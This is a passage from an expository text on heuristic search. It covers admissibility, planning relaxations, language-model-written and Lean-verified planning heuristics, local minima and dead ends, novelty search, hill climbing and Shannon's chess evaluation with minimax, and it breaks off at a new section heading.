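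Suppose the destination is 3 miles east and 4 miles north, so the straight-line distance is 5 miles. Hart and colleagues suggested that a program could avoid calculating the square root by using half the sum of the two distances, here 3.5 miles. This estimate is still admissible, although the program may explore a few more cities. Designers sometimes overestimate on purpose, for example by using the full sum, 7 miles. That isn't admissible, but roads are usually a good deal longer than straight lines, so the program will usually still find the shortest route, often with less searching.

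**Weighted A\***, which goes back to Pohl (1970), multiplies an admissible heuristic by a weight *w* of at least 1, so that *f(s) = g(s) + w·h(s)*. In his slides, Thayer, in *Fast Bounded Suboptimal Search*, gives a short proof that the resulting path costs at most *w* times the cheapest. It uses the same open state *n*:

```
f(n) = g(n) + w·h(n)  ≤  w·(g(n) + d(n))  =  w·C
```

With *w* = 2 on the 8-puzzle, a move that brings a tile closer to home lowers *f* by 1, and a move away raises it by 3. The program therefore keeps following a line of moves that brings tiles closer to home, where ordinary A\* would check every other board with an equal or lower score. The solution may be up to twice the shortest length, although in practice it is usually much closer to the shortest. As *w* grows, the number of moves already made matters less, and the search approaches greedy best-first search, which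 can get stuck for a long time where *h* is misleadingly low.

The heuristic only guides all these searches, so A\* would not accept a state that fails the goal test even if *h* were random. A bad *h* can make the search take more time or memory, or return a worse path. It can also prevent the program from reaching the goal, because many planners treat a state with an infinite *h* as a dead end and discard it. If *h* is wrongly infinite for a state on the only route to the goal, the program finds no solution.

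### Heuristics from easier problems

Designers usually obtain an admissible heuristic by **relaxing** the problem, which means removing some of its rules. They solve the easier problem exactly and use the cost of its solution as the estimate. Every solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the optimal relaxed solution cannot cost more than the optimal original one.

In the 8-puzzle, a tile may move only to a neighbouring square, and only if that square is empty. Without the rule that the square must be empty, each tile can move directly to its goal square, and the number of moves is the sum of the tiles' distances from their goal squares. Ignoring both rules gives the number of misplaced tiles, since each one then needs a single move. This is the weaker estimate because it ignores more of the rules. On a road map, ignoring the rule that a car has to stay on the roads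 gives the straight-line distance.

Planning programs can relax a problem automatically because it is written in a standard form. A state is a list of facts that are true. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the program can use it; *add effects*, which it makes true; and *delete effects*, which it makes false. In the **delete relaxation**, the program ignores the delete effects, so a fact that has become true stays true. For example, if a robot drives from one room to another, it counts as being in both.

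In the three-block task from the last section, C stands on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. In the relaxed problem, the program still has to move C off A, put A on B and put B on C, so the estimate is 3, which is also the true cost. Moving C to the table lowers the estimate to 2. Putting B on C first completes one of the two subgoals but leaves the estimate at 3, because the program would then have to take B off C, move C off A and put A on B. A\* therefore moves C to the table first and goes straight to the three-move solution, which a program that finishes one subgoal at a time cannot find.

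Once B is on C, the relaxation estimates the remaining cost as 3, but the true cost is 4, because the program has to take B off C and later put it back. The relaxation ignores delete effects, so "B is on C" stays true even while B is on the table, and the estimate leaves out the move that puts B back.

Finding the lowest-cost relaxed plan, whose cost is known as *h+*, is itself a hard problem. The FF heuristic, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel introduced with their planner FF in 2001, quickly finds some relaxed plan and adds up the costs of its actions. This plan may not have the lowest cost, so the heuristic can overestimate and is not admissible. It became one of the most widely used heuristics for planners that accept any valid plan. *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* (Helmert and Mattmüller, 2008) compared *h+* and several other admissible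 heuristics with the true cost on benchmarks from the International Planning Competition. The paper found that *h+* was usually proportional to the true cost, while some of the others could underestimate it by arbitrarily large factors.

### Nearly perfect heuristics

In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2008) tested whether a sufficiently accurate heuristic makes search easy. They used heuristics better than anyone is likely to have in practice, equal to the true remaining cost minus a small constant *c*, and never below zero. They counted the states that A\* has to explore to prove that no cheaper plan exists.

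One of their domains was Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. These are their lower bounds for three of the competition's tasks:

| Balls | Shortest plan | Reachable states | Explored with *c* = 1 | Explored with *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 steps | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 10 | 29 steps | 68,608 | 34,301 | 68,586 |
| 16 | 47 steps | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

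A\* has to explore about half of all reachable states when the heuristic's estimate is off by one step, and nearly all of them when it is off by three, so at that point the heuristic barely helps.

This happens because the robot can carry the balls in any order, and each order leads through different states. When the number of balls is even, almost every state with an even number of balls in each room lies on some shortest plan. For such a state, the cost so far and the true remaining cost add up to *C*. If the heuristic is 1 too low, *f* is *C* − 1, and A\* has to explore every state with *f* below *C* before it can rule out a shorter plan.

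In a blocks task in which the top block of a tower has to go to the bottom, A\* using a heuristic with an error of 1 must explore at least 3,748 states for nine blocks and about 103 million for fifteen. Pohl proved in 1977 that A\* needs only a linear number of steps when the error is constant. Helmert and Röger point out that his proof assumes a single goal state and at most one route to each state, whereas the common planning benchmarks have many routes to the same state.

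The results apply to programs that must find a cheapest plan. In 2008, FF solved all twenty standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds, while two of the best optimal planners solved no more than eight. Helmert and Röger concluded that the hard part of optimal planning is proving that no shorter plan exists. They thought that refining the heuristic beyond a certain point was "basically fruitless", and that designers should change other parts of the search. For example, a program that treats the balls in Gripper as interchangeable can solve tasks of any size in polynomial time.

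### Heuristics written by language models

For decades, researchers wrote planning heuristics by hand, and the best ones took years of work. Some heuristics, such as FF's, work for any task in the standard form. Others apply to one *domain*, a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions, such as stacking blocks. These can be more accurate, but each domain needs a new one, and language models can now do much of the work of writing them.

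Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models to write heuristics in Python. For each domain, the prompt contained the domain's description, its smallest and largest training tasks, two examples of heuristics for other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. They sent the same prompt 25 times and ran each resulting program in a greedy best-first search on the training tasks, with up to five minutes per task. They kept the program that solved the most tasks, choosing the faster one in a tie. They did not show the models the results or ask them to revise their code.

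The test set consisted of 90 tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many were much larger than the training tasks. In the blocks domain, for example, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. In the same Python planner, FF solved 243 of the 720 tasks and the heuristics from DeepSeek R1 solved 373. Three of the other four models also beat FF, solving 283 to 305 tasks, but the fourth, a small distilled version of R1, solved only 214. R1's heuristics in the Python planner even beat hand-written ones in a much faster C++ planner, where FF solved 295 tasks and the best of the others solved 324. All the experiments together cost about seven dollars.

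The gains were uneven. R1's heuristics solved 66 blocks tasks to FF's 24. They also solved 70 tasks to FF's 30 in Spanner, where a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collects single-use spanners and tightens nuts at the end. In Floortile, though, R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks and FF solved 10. The blocks heuristic is simple enough for a person to have written. For each misplaced block, it adds 1, plus 2 for every block on top of that block. Both the blocks and Spanner heuristics can overestimate the distance to the goal.

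Corrêa and colleagues accepted plans of any length, so they did not need admissible heuristics. Their results show that the heuristic affects the plan itself, although they describe it as affecting only how efficiently the planner finds a solution. In Miconic, a domain about a lift and its passengers, the plans found with R1's heuristic grew longer than those found with FF as the tasks got larger. Every plan was still valid, because the search algorithm applied the actions and checked the goal.

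In the workshop paper *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) tried to improve on heuristics that work in every domain. They had three language models repeatedly rewrite C++ heuristics, tested each new version on training tasks, and kept a varied set of the best to rewrite further. After 320 rounds per run, the best heuristic solved 368 of 720 unseen tasks, compared with 352 for the strongest of 19 hand-written ones and 350 for FF.

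This lead is narrow, and it is probably slightly overstated because Gestrin and Seipp chose the evolved heuristics that did best on the test tasks, although they also compared them with the best of the 19. The winning program is a version of FF with added penalties, for example when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same variable. It evolved from a heuristic that gives no guidance, and the models were not given FF's code during that run, so Gestrin and Seipp concluded that the models had memorised it. The evolved heuristics are not guaranteed to be admissible, so they are unsuitable for finding optimal plans.

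### Heuristics with proofs

Testing cannot establish that a heuristic is admissible, because an admissible heuristic must not overestimate the distance to the goal in any state of any task, including tasks far larger than those tested. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model write a proof of admissibility along with each heuristic. They used Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. The proof is about the same code that the planner runs.

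For each domain, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the heuristic, the proof, and checks for any assumptions the proof needed, such as that no more than one block sits directly on another. It ran the planner on the training tasks and revised its work until it judged that it could not improve the heuristic. A separate program then rebuilt everything and rejected any proof with skipped steps or new axioms. A heuristic that always returns zero is admissible but useless, so this program also required the search to solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and to explore fewer states on the tasks that both solved.

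Each proof shows that the heuristic is consistent, which implies that it is admissible. This involves looking at one action at a time. In Miconic, the heuristic is:

```
h = 2 × passengers waiting + passengers in the lift + floors still to visit
```

The estimate *h* adds the number of boarding and exit actions still needed to the number of floors still to be visited. A waiting passenger needs two actions, one to get in and one to get out, and a passenger already in the lift needs one. The floors counted are those where someone is waiting or wants to get out, excluding the lift's current floor. Moving the lift can remove at most one floor from the count. Letting a passenger in or out lowers the number of passenger actions by exactly 1 and doesn't remove a floor, because the current floor isn't counted. No action therefore lowers *h* by more than 1. When every passenger has arrived, *h* is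 zero.

The model produced a heuristic and an accepted proof for all thirteen domains that Pereira and colleagues tried, in an average of 70 minutes and for about 17 dollars each. Both planners had 300 seconds per task:

| Test tasks | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from ten competition domains | 221 | 281 |
| 270 from three new domains | 51 | 67 |

Without guidance from a heuristic, LeanPlan solved 154 of the competition tasks and Scorpion 157, so more efficient code does not explain the difference. Much of LeanPlan's lead came from Spanner, where its heuristic detects when the worker has too few spanners left to finish. Without Spanner, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion 191, and Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten domains. Pereira and colleagues used a single language model and ran it once per domain, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across models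 or runs.

LeanPlan's proof of admissibility and its proofs about the search together guarantee that any plan the planner returns is valid and optimal for the task as written. This holds for tasks of any size that pass the checks. LeanPlan rejected the three of the 1,170 test tasks that failed them.

The proof does not guarantee that LeanPlan will find a plan in time, and the planner left more than two thirds of the test tasks unsolved. The proof also does not establish that a task is impossible when the search finds no plan. The guarantee relies on parts that Pereira and colleagues did not verify, including Lean's compiler and the program that reads the task.

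The main limitation is that the guarantee concerns only the written description of the task, so it leaves the specification gap open. Pereira and colleagues warn that a provably optimal plan may still be unsafe or wasteful in reality if the description is inaccurate. One of their checks found such an error in the competition's own training tasks. In a task about robots that paint floor tiles, the description listed one tile as both clear and occupied by a robot, so a second robot could have moved onto it. Hart and colleagues made a similar point in 1968 about algorithms that advocates praised for finding the path with the fewest steps. If the steps have different costs, that path may not have the lowest total cost, and they held that an investigator's first responsibility is to make sure the model fits the problem.

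## Local minima, plateaus and dead ends

A search guided by a score can get stuck even when the goal test is correct and the scoring function never changes. Sometimes every available step makes the score worse, or no step changes it. The score can also keep improving as the search moves into a state from which it cannot reach the goal. In a river-crossing puzzle, one of the tasks that Ernst and Newell gave GPS, a sensible measure of progress can easily stop the search.

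### Missionaries and cannibals

Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people and cannot cross empty. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on a bank where there is at least one missionary, they eat the missionaries, so the program rejects any crossing that leads to this. The goal test checks that all six people are on the far bank. An obvious measure of progress is the number of people still on the first bank, which starts at 6 and has to reach 0. The shortest solutions take 11 crossings. This is one of them, with M for a missionary and C for a cannibal:

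```
crossing     in the boat    first bank afterwards    count
start                       M M M C C C                6
 1  over     C C            M M M C                    4
 2  back     C              M M M C C                  5
 3  over     C C            M M M                      3
 4  back     C              M M M C                    4
 5  over     M M            M C                        2
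 6  back     M C            M M C C                    4
 7  over     M M            C C                        2
 8  back     C              C C C                      3
 9  over     C C            C                          1
10  back     C              C C                        2
11  over     C C            nobody                     0
```

Hill climbing stops after one crossing. The count is then 4, and every next state has a count of 5 or 6 because somebody has to bring the boat back. The program has reached a **local minimum**, a non-goal state whose estimated distance is lower than that of every state one step away. In this puzzle, every non-goal state with the boat on the far bank is a local minimum.

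A programmer can remove these traps by treating a round trip as a single step, so that the program compares only states with the boat on the first bank. The counts along the solution are then 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 0. The third round trip, crossings 5 and 6, leaves the count at 4. Two missionaries row over, and a missionary and a cannibal have to come back, since either of them returning alone would leave cannibals in the majority on one bank. Of the other round trips possible from the state before this trip, one raises the count to 5 and the rest return to the same state.

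The two states with a count of 4 form a **plateau**, a connected region of states with the same score, so the measure can't be used to choose between them. A program that accepts only improvements stops at the first, with four people on the wrong side. If it also accepts equal scores, it can move to the second and then lower the count to 3, but it could just as well go back to the first.

Best-first search does not stop in either case, because it keeps the states it has passed over. The puzzle has only sixteen reachable states, so the search can get through them even in a poor order. Whether a program gets stuck therefore depends on the steps it can take and how much it remembers, as well as on the measure.

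### Minsky on hill climbing

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described hill climbing as a way to adjust the inputs of a black box to maximise its output. The program makes a small change to each input, works out which direction improves the output most, moves that way, and repeats until no small change helps. Minsky thought the method's great virtue was that the number of trials needed to find the direction grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

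When a function is being maximised, the equivalent of a local minimum is a false peak. Minsky accepted that false peaks were troublesome, but he thought that for really difficult problems it was usually harder to find any significant peak at all. The known success functions for such problems often had what he called the "Mesa Phenomenon", in which a small change in an input usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so the landscape consists mostly of flat regions. A combination lock is an extreme case, because it stays shut whether one digit is wrong or all of them are. Small steps within a flat region don't show a program which direction leads uphill, and if it takes steps large enough to leave the region, it is no longer hill climbing.

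Minsky suggested that hill climbing might still work with a different "heuristic connection", his term for a program's source of information about which trials are similar. Treating a round trip as one step in the river puzzle is such a change, because it changes which states are neighbours but does not change the measure.

He also pointed out that a program that can only compare two trials to find the better one has no goal. Its user can only ask it to do its best in the time available. It cannot distinguish a false peak from success, whereas a program with a goal test can at least detect that it has failed.

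### Enforced hill climbing

The planner FF, whose heuristic counts the actions in a relaxed plan, deals with local minima and plateaus through its main search method, **enforced hill climbing**. From the current state, FF examines all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on, until it finds one with a lower estimate. It moves there, discards the other states and repeats the process. If this fails, FF starts over with best-first search. The work in each round grows exponentially with the depth, so enforced hill climbing is fast only if a better state is always close by.

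In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2005) studied when this is so, using *h+*, the length of the shortest relaxed plan, as the estimate. He defined an *exit* as a state that has the same estimate as the current one and a neighbour with a lower estimate. On some plateaus, which he called benches, the search can reach an exit without changing the estimate. On others, which he called local minima, it has to pass through states with higher estimates. The exit distance is the number of steps to the nearest exit, even if the path goes through states with higher estimates.

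In one of his examples, with numbers filled in, a van starts at a depot carrying two parcels, one for each of two towns. A one-way road leads from the depot to each town, and a two-way road with ten stretches joins the towns. The relaxed plan has four actions, so the estimate is 4: drive to the first town, drive to the second, and unload each parcel. This plan works because ignoring delete effects leaves the van at the depot even after it has driven away. In the real problem, the van can't return to the depot once it has driven to either town, and the estimate jumps to 12, for ten stretches of road and two deliveries. The estimate does not fall below 4 until the tenth step, so enforced hill climbing has to search ten steps deep. It would have to search deeper if the road between the towns were longer.

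Hoffmann proved that this cannot happen if three conditions hold:

- the heuristic detects every dead end
- whenever an action can begin a shortest real plan, it can also begin a shortest relaxed plan
- every action can be undone, or deletes nothing that matters later

The argument follows a shortest real plan one action at a time. Before each action, there is a shortest relaxed plan that starts with it. After the action, replacing the first step of that relaxed plan with the action that undoes it gives a relaxed plan for the new state. The undoing action restores whatever was deleted, and whatever was added remains because the relaxation never deletes anything. The new relaxed plan is no longer than the old one, so the estimate never rises along the real plan, and there may be benches on the way but no local minima. The van breaks the third condition because it cannot return along a one-way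 road.

### Thirty planning domains

Hoffmann examined thirty domains that researchers commonly used to test planners, including all those from the first four international competitions. He proved his results for tasks of every size, and each row below adds a condition to the one above it:

| Property of *h+* | Domains, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| It detects every dead end | 24 |
| The exit distance from local minima also has a fixed limit | 17 |
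| The exit distance from benches also has a fixed limit | 12 |

Thirteen of the seventeen domains in the second row have no local minima. In the twelve domains in the last row, enforced hill climbing with *h+* takes polynomial time. In practice, FF excelled in eleven of these twelve. The exception, a domain about deadlocked philosophers, had an unusually high limit of 31 steps.

The Tower of Hanoi has no local minima under *h+* but fails the last condition. The estimate equals the number of discs not yet in their final position, and no disc counts as final until all the larger ones are in place. With ten discs, the estimate stays at 10 for the first 511 moves of the shortest solution and drops to 9 on the 512th, which moves the largest disc. GPS solved the three-disc puzzle without a wrong move because its list of differences ranked the discs by size. The count treats all discs alike, so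 it does not guide the program in moving the smaller discs out of the largest one's way.

The formulation of the problem also matters. In one version of the blocks domain, a block moves directly from one place to another. In a second version, a robot arm picks the block up and puts it down as separate actions. Hoffmann found no local minima in the first version, but in the second, exits from local minima can be arbitrarily far away. Suppose the arm is holding C, B stands on A, and the goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The program should put C down first, but this raises the estimate from 3 to 4. Stacking C on B keeps the estimate at 3, but then the only possible move is to take C off again. As in the Sussman anomaly, the program has to undo a subgoal that looks finished.

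These proofs concern *h+*, which FF only approximates. To see how much difference this makes, Hoffmann generated random tasks in twenty of the domains and sampled a hundred states from each task. He checked whether each state had a path to the goal along which the approximate estimate never rose. In eleven of the thirteen domains without local minima under *h+*, nearly every sampled state had such a path. In 220 of 230 groups of tasks, every sampled state had one. The Tower of Hanoi was one of the other two domains, and in its larger tasks almost no sampled state had one. A domain without local minima under *h+* can therefore have them under an approximation of it.

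### Dead ends

Both a local minimum and a plateau have a way out, even if it is long. A **dead end** is a state from which no goal can be reached. If the heuristic gives it an infinite estimate, the program can discard it at once. An unrecognised dead end is dangerous because its estimate is finite, like that of an ordinary state. Enforced hill climbing is especially vulnerable because it moves to the first better state it finds and discards the alternatives.

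Dead ends require steps that the program cannot undo. In ten of Hoffmann's domains every step is reversible, and in ten more some steps are irreversible but never lead to a dead end. Four have dead ends that *h+* always detects. The other six have dead ends that it can miss, and the search can go arbitrarily deep into them. In Mystery, a transport domain with limited fuel, the relaxed plan can use fuel that the vehicles have already burnt. In Airport, two planes that block each other's path can pass through each other in the relaxed plan. FF was among the best planners for Freecell, the card game, but often ran into unrecognised dead ends in the larger deals.

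The Spanner domain shows how a score can lead a search into a dead end. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, picking up single-use spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. Suppose the worker has one spanner, is five steps from the end, and has three nuts to tighten. In the delete relaxation a used spanner stays usable, so one spanner is enough for all three nuts, and *h+* is 8 (five steps plus three tightenings). Picking up a second spanner leaves the estimate at 8. Walking past it lowers the estimate to 7, but makes the task impossible if the worker needed that spanner.

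This probably explains why traditional heuristics did so badly in Spanner. In the C++ planner, each of the six that Corrêa and colleagues tried solved 30 of the 90 tasks, no more than an unguided search. DeepSeek R1's more successful heuristic assigns each loose nut an available spanner and adds a large penalty for any nut left without one. This makes the dead ends score badly, although it does not prove that they are unsolvable.

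### Accurate estimates and useful rankings

It would be natural to expect a more accurate heuristic to have fewer traps. Wilt and Ruml (2016), in *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search*, showed that this is not always true. They used a twelve-disc Tower of Hanoi with four pegs and took their estimates from *pattern databases*, tables of exact solution lengths for a simpler puzzle that leaves out some of the pieces. One heuristic looked up only the eight largest discs. The other added a value from a second table for the four smallest, so its estimates were never lower and still never too high. These are the average numbers of states explored over 51 puzzles:

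| Heuristic | A\* | Greedy best-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Eight largest discs | 4,618,913 | 771 |
| Eight largest plus four smallest | 2,153,558 | 36,023 |

The extra information halved the work for A\* but increased it nearly fiftyfold for greedy search. A\* has to rule out every better route, and higher admissible estimates rule out more of them. Greedy search uses the estimate only to choose which state to expand next.

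With the eight-disc table, there is always a path to the goal along which the estimate never rises. The four small discs can always move out of the way without affecting the table's value, and they have only 256 arrangements for each arrangement of the large ones. With the second table added, the estimate falls as the small discs move onto the target peg, although they will have to come off again to let a large disc through. In one of Wilt and Ruml's illustrations, a state with the large discs almost finished scores 10 because the small ones are badly placed. Another state, much further from the goal, scores 9, so greedy search explores it and all its promising descendants first.

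A heuristic's average error was a poor predictor of how well greedy search would do. Wilt and Ruml compared two versions of an eleven-tile sliding puzzle. When every slide cost the same, the estimates were off by 33 per cent on average, and greedy search was the fastest method they tried. When tile *n* cost 1/*n* to move, the average error was only 29 per cent, but greedy search was slower than weighted A\* with a moderate weight. Dividing a perfect heuristic by a thousand would make its error very large but would not affect greedy search, because the states would stay in the same order.

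Wilt and Ruml proposed a measure called **goal distance rank correlation**, which compares the heuristic's ranking of states with a ranking by the number of steps to the nearest goal. It is the share of pairs of states that the heuristic puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Doran and Michie had judged their evaluation functions in a similar way in 1966. In Wilt and Ruml's ten main test problems, greedy search worked well in the six with a value above about 0.4 and badly in the four below it.

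When steps differ in cost, it matters whether a heuristic estimates the remaining steps or the remaining cost. In a route-finding problem with low-cost local streets and high-cost links between cities, the heuristic's rank correlation was 0.62 with remaining cost but only 0.12 with remaining steps, and greedy search did badly. In related work, Wilt and Ruml (2015) found in *Speedy Versus Greedy Search* that heuristics that estimate the number of steps tend to have smaller local minima than those that estimate cost.

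The threshold of 0.4 describes a small set of problems and is not a general rule. In a better-connected version of the route-finding problem, the heuristic had almost no correlation with the number of steps, but greedy search still worked because the estimates followed the true cost so closely. Wilt and Ruml also used the correlation to design a heuristic. Their program built a pattern database for the sliding puzzle by repeatedly choosing the addition that most improved the correlation. With this database, greedy search explored 427 states on average, compared with 17,641 for a typical database of six tiles. In *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, Chrestien, Pevný and colleagues (2023) made the corresponding argument for heuristics learned from solved problems.

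### Deceptive measures

A measure is *deceptive* when improving it leads the search away from the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested an extreme response: to stop measuring progress altogether. They used evolutionary search, in which a program keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, and produces new candidates by slightly altering those that score well.

Each candidate was a small neural network that steered a simulated robot through a maze using the robot's sensors. The aim was to find such a controller, although an ordinary path-finding program would solve the maze easily. One version of the search scored each network by how close the robot was to the exit when its time ran out. In the hard maze this score was deceptive, because some blind alleys ended near the exit on the wrong side of a wall, while the correct route first led away from the exit.

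The other version used **novelty search**, which Lehman and Stanley had introduced in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). It scored a network by how far the robot's final position was from the nearest final positions of other networks, both current ones and a stored selection of earlier ones. The score did not depend on where the exit was, but the program still checked whether a robot had reached it, so both versions had the same goal test.

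Each version was run 40 times per maze. In the medium maze, both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the distance measure about 56,000. In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the distance measure in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so the distance measure was no better than random selection in that maze.

Lehman and Stanley concluded that some problems are best solved by ignoring the objective. Their maze experiment supports a narrower claim, because the search discarded a misleading score but kept the test for success. They also defined novelty by hand, as a new final position, which suits a maze because the outer walls limit the number of places where a robot can end up. Once robots have stopped in all the easily reached places, the only new ones are further along the route.

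When Lehman and Stanley removed the maze's outer walls, a robot could drive off in any direction and always end up somewhere new. Novelty search rarely solved this version and no longer had a clear advantage over the distance measure. Novelty spreads the search out, and in a very large space most of the places it reaches are useless. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student project, found that a blend of novelty and distance was more efficient than either alone in unconstrained mazes, but this is thin evidence for the blend.

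### Ways out

Less drastic methods keep the progress measure and change how the search responds when it gets stuck. A common test is the eight-queens puzzle, in which eight queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Plain hill climbing starts with one queen at a random place in each column, counts the pairs that attack each other, and keeps making whichever move within a column lowers the count most. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, it solves 14 per cent of random starts, in about four moves, and gets stuck on the rest after about three.

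**Sideways moves** let the program accept a state with an equal score. When allowed up to a hundred in a row, the program solves 94 per cent of the starts, but each attempt takes longer, with about 21 moves for a success and 64 for a failure. Without a limit, it could circle on a plateau forever. Sideways moves do not help in a local minimum where every neighbour is worse.

**Restarts** abandon a stuck search and begin again from another random state. Plain hill climbing succeeds 14 per cent of the time, so it needs about seven attempts (six failures and a success), or roughly 22 moves. The version with sideways moves needs about 25 if it also restarts after a failure. Restarting discards the failed attempt's progress, which is a small loss when an attempt lasts three moves. It also depends on being free to start anywhere. Eight queens allows any starting arrangement because only the final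 board matters. The river puzzle has a fixed start and its solution is the route, so a program that always picks the best move in the same way would get stuck in the same place each time.

**Simulated annealing**, which Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi introduced in 1983, sometimes accepts a worse state. The program picks a random neighbour and always moves there if it is better. If the neighbour is worse by Δ, the program moves there with probability *e*^(−Δ/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* starts high and gradually falls. The sixth crossing in the river puzzle raises the count by 2. At a temperature of 1, the program would accept that crossing about 14 per cent of the times it came up, and at 0.25 only about 0.03 per cent. The search therefore accepts almost any move early in the run and later behaves like hill climbing. If the temperature falls slowly enough, annealing finds the best state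 with a probability that approaches 1, but such schedules are usually far too slow to use, and faster ones lose the guarantee. Annealing is also a poor choice where there are dead ends, because the program cannot recover from a step into one.

**Novelty-based pruning** uses novelty differently from the maze experiments. Iterated width search, which Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner introduced for planning in 2012, searches breadth first and discards any state that contains nothing new. In the narrowest version, a state has to make a single fact true for the first time. In the next, it has to contain a new pair of facts. The number of states that survive therefore depends on the number of facts or pairs, which is usually far smaller than the number of possible states. The search does not use the progress measure, so a plateau can't hold it up.

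The drawback is that the program may discard the only route to the goal. In the river puzzle, let the facts be the number of missionaries on the first bank, the number of cannibals there, and the side the boat is on. The narrowest version fails after one crossing. When a cannibal brings the boat back, there are three missionaries and two cannibals on the first bank. Both numbers and that boat position have already occurred in the search, so the program discards the state. If it checks pairs of facts instead, it keeps the state because "two cannibals on the first bank" together with "boat on the first bank" is new, and it goes on to find an 11-crossing solution.

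## Position scores that stand in for winning

The river puzzle is small enough to search to the end, but a chess program usually has to move before any line it examines reaches checkmate, so it uses the score from its evaluation function as a substitute for winning. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore settled for "a tolerably good game" and asked what kind of score would produce one.

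### An exact score and an approximate one

Under perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a draw, or a win for Black. Shannon wrote this as an exact evaluation function, here from the machine's point of view:

```
f(P) = +1    P is a won position
f(P) =  0    P is a drawn position
f(P) = -1    P is a lost position
```

A machine that could calculate this function would play perfectly by looking one move ahead and choosing a move with the highest value. This is possible for some games, including Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one of several piles and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can evaluate a position by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is in a losing position. Otherwise, that player can win. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, which gives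 counts of 2, 1 and 2. The middle count is odd, so the player about to move can win. Taking two matches from the first pile leaves 001, 100 and 101, with counts of 2, 0 and 2, which puts the opponent in a losing position.

Nobody knows a simple exact function for chess, and Shannon thought that there probably never would be one. For his approximate *f(P)*, he took White's number of each item below, subtracted Black's, multiplied the difference by the weight, and added up the results:

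| Item counted for each side | Weight |
|---|---|
| Kings | 200 |
| Queens | 9 |
| Rooks | 5 |
| Bishops and knights | 3 |
| Pawns | 1 |
| Doubled, backward and isolated pawns | −0.5 |
| Legal moves available (mobility) | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are hard to defend, so they count against the side that has them. Suppose White has a rook, a bishop and a knight against two rooks, and each side has six pawns. The pieces give 5(1 − 2) + 3(1 + 1) = +1. If Black has one isolated pawn and White has none, White gains 0.5. If White has 35 legal moves and Black has 30, White gains another 0.5. The position then scores +2.

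Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as his own rough estimates and the whole formula as an illustration. He thought a full version needed many more terms, and his appendix suggests some, including rooks on open files, passed pawns and attacks on squares next to the king. The king's weight of 200 brings checkmate into the same sum, and any number larger than the sum of all the other terms would work. Nine queens and a full set of rooks, bishops and knights add up to only 103, so no amount of material can outweigh a king.

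The other weights come from the experience of chess players. Shannon wrote that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that a particular position could probably contradict any of them. A king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a bare king, but a king and one pawn can often win because the pawn may become a queen. A program choosing between these endings by adding up piece values would take the knights, worth 6 points, over the pawn, worth 1, and draw.

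The approximate function has one advantage over the exact one, which is that it gives a range of values. Shannon thought this was appropriate, since a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win and a player who is a pawn ahead may have a very difficult one. Perfect players would not need this distinction. Shannon imagined two of them sitting down at the board and looking over the pieces, after which one resigns or they agree to a draw.

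### Minimax

To allow for the opponent's replies, the program uses the **minimax** rule and chooses the move with the best guaranteed score. Shannon's illustration gives White three possible moves and Black three replies to each, so the program evaluates nine positions. It first takes the lowest of the three scores that follow each White move:

```
White's move      lowest score among Black's three replies
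upper                 +1
middle                -7
lower                 -6
```

It then takes the highest of these minimums, +1, and plays the upper move. If another reply to the middle move would have left White a queen ahead, the value of that move would still be −7, because Black would not choose that reply. In symbols, the program picks the first move *Mi* that gives

```
max over Mi  of  min over Mij  of  f(Mij Mi P)
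```

where *Mij* is a reply to *Mi*, and *Mij Mi P* is the position after both. For a deeper search, the program adds another maximum and another minimum for each further pair of moves. Programmers measure depth in **plies**. A ply is one move by one player, so Shannon's example is two plies deep.

A backed-up value of +1 guarantees that the program can reach a position scored at least +1 two plies later, but whether that position is won depends on how well *f* reflects winning. Changing a weight in *f* changes what the program plays for. Shannon noted that giving high values to positional weaknesses such as isolated pawns would produce a positional player, without any change to the rules or the search.

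Looking three moves ahead for each side requires about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each. Shannon therefore preferred a selective search that would follow forcing moves further and skip pointless ones. It would score only quiet positions, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side is briefly a queen ahead.

### Wins that never arrive

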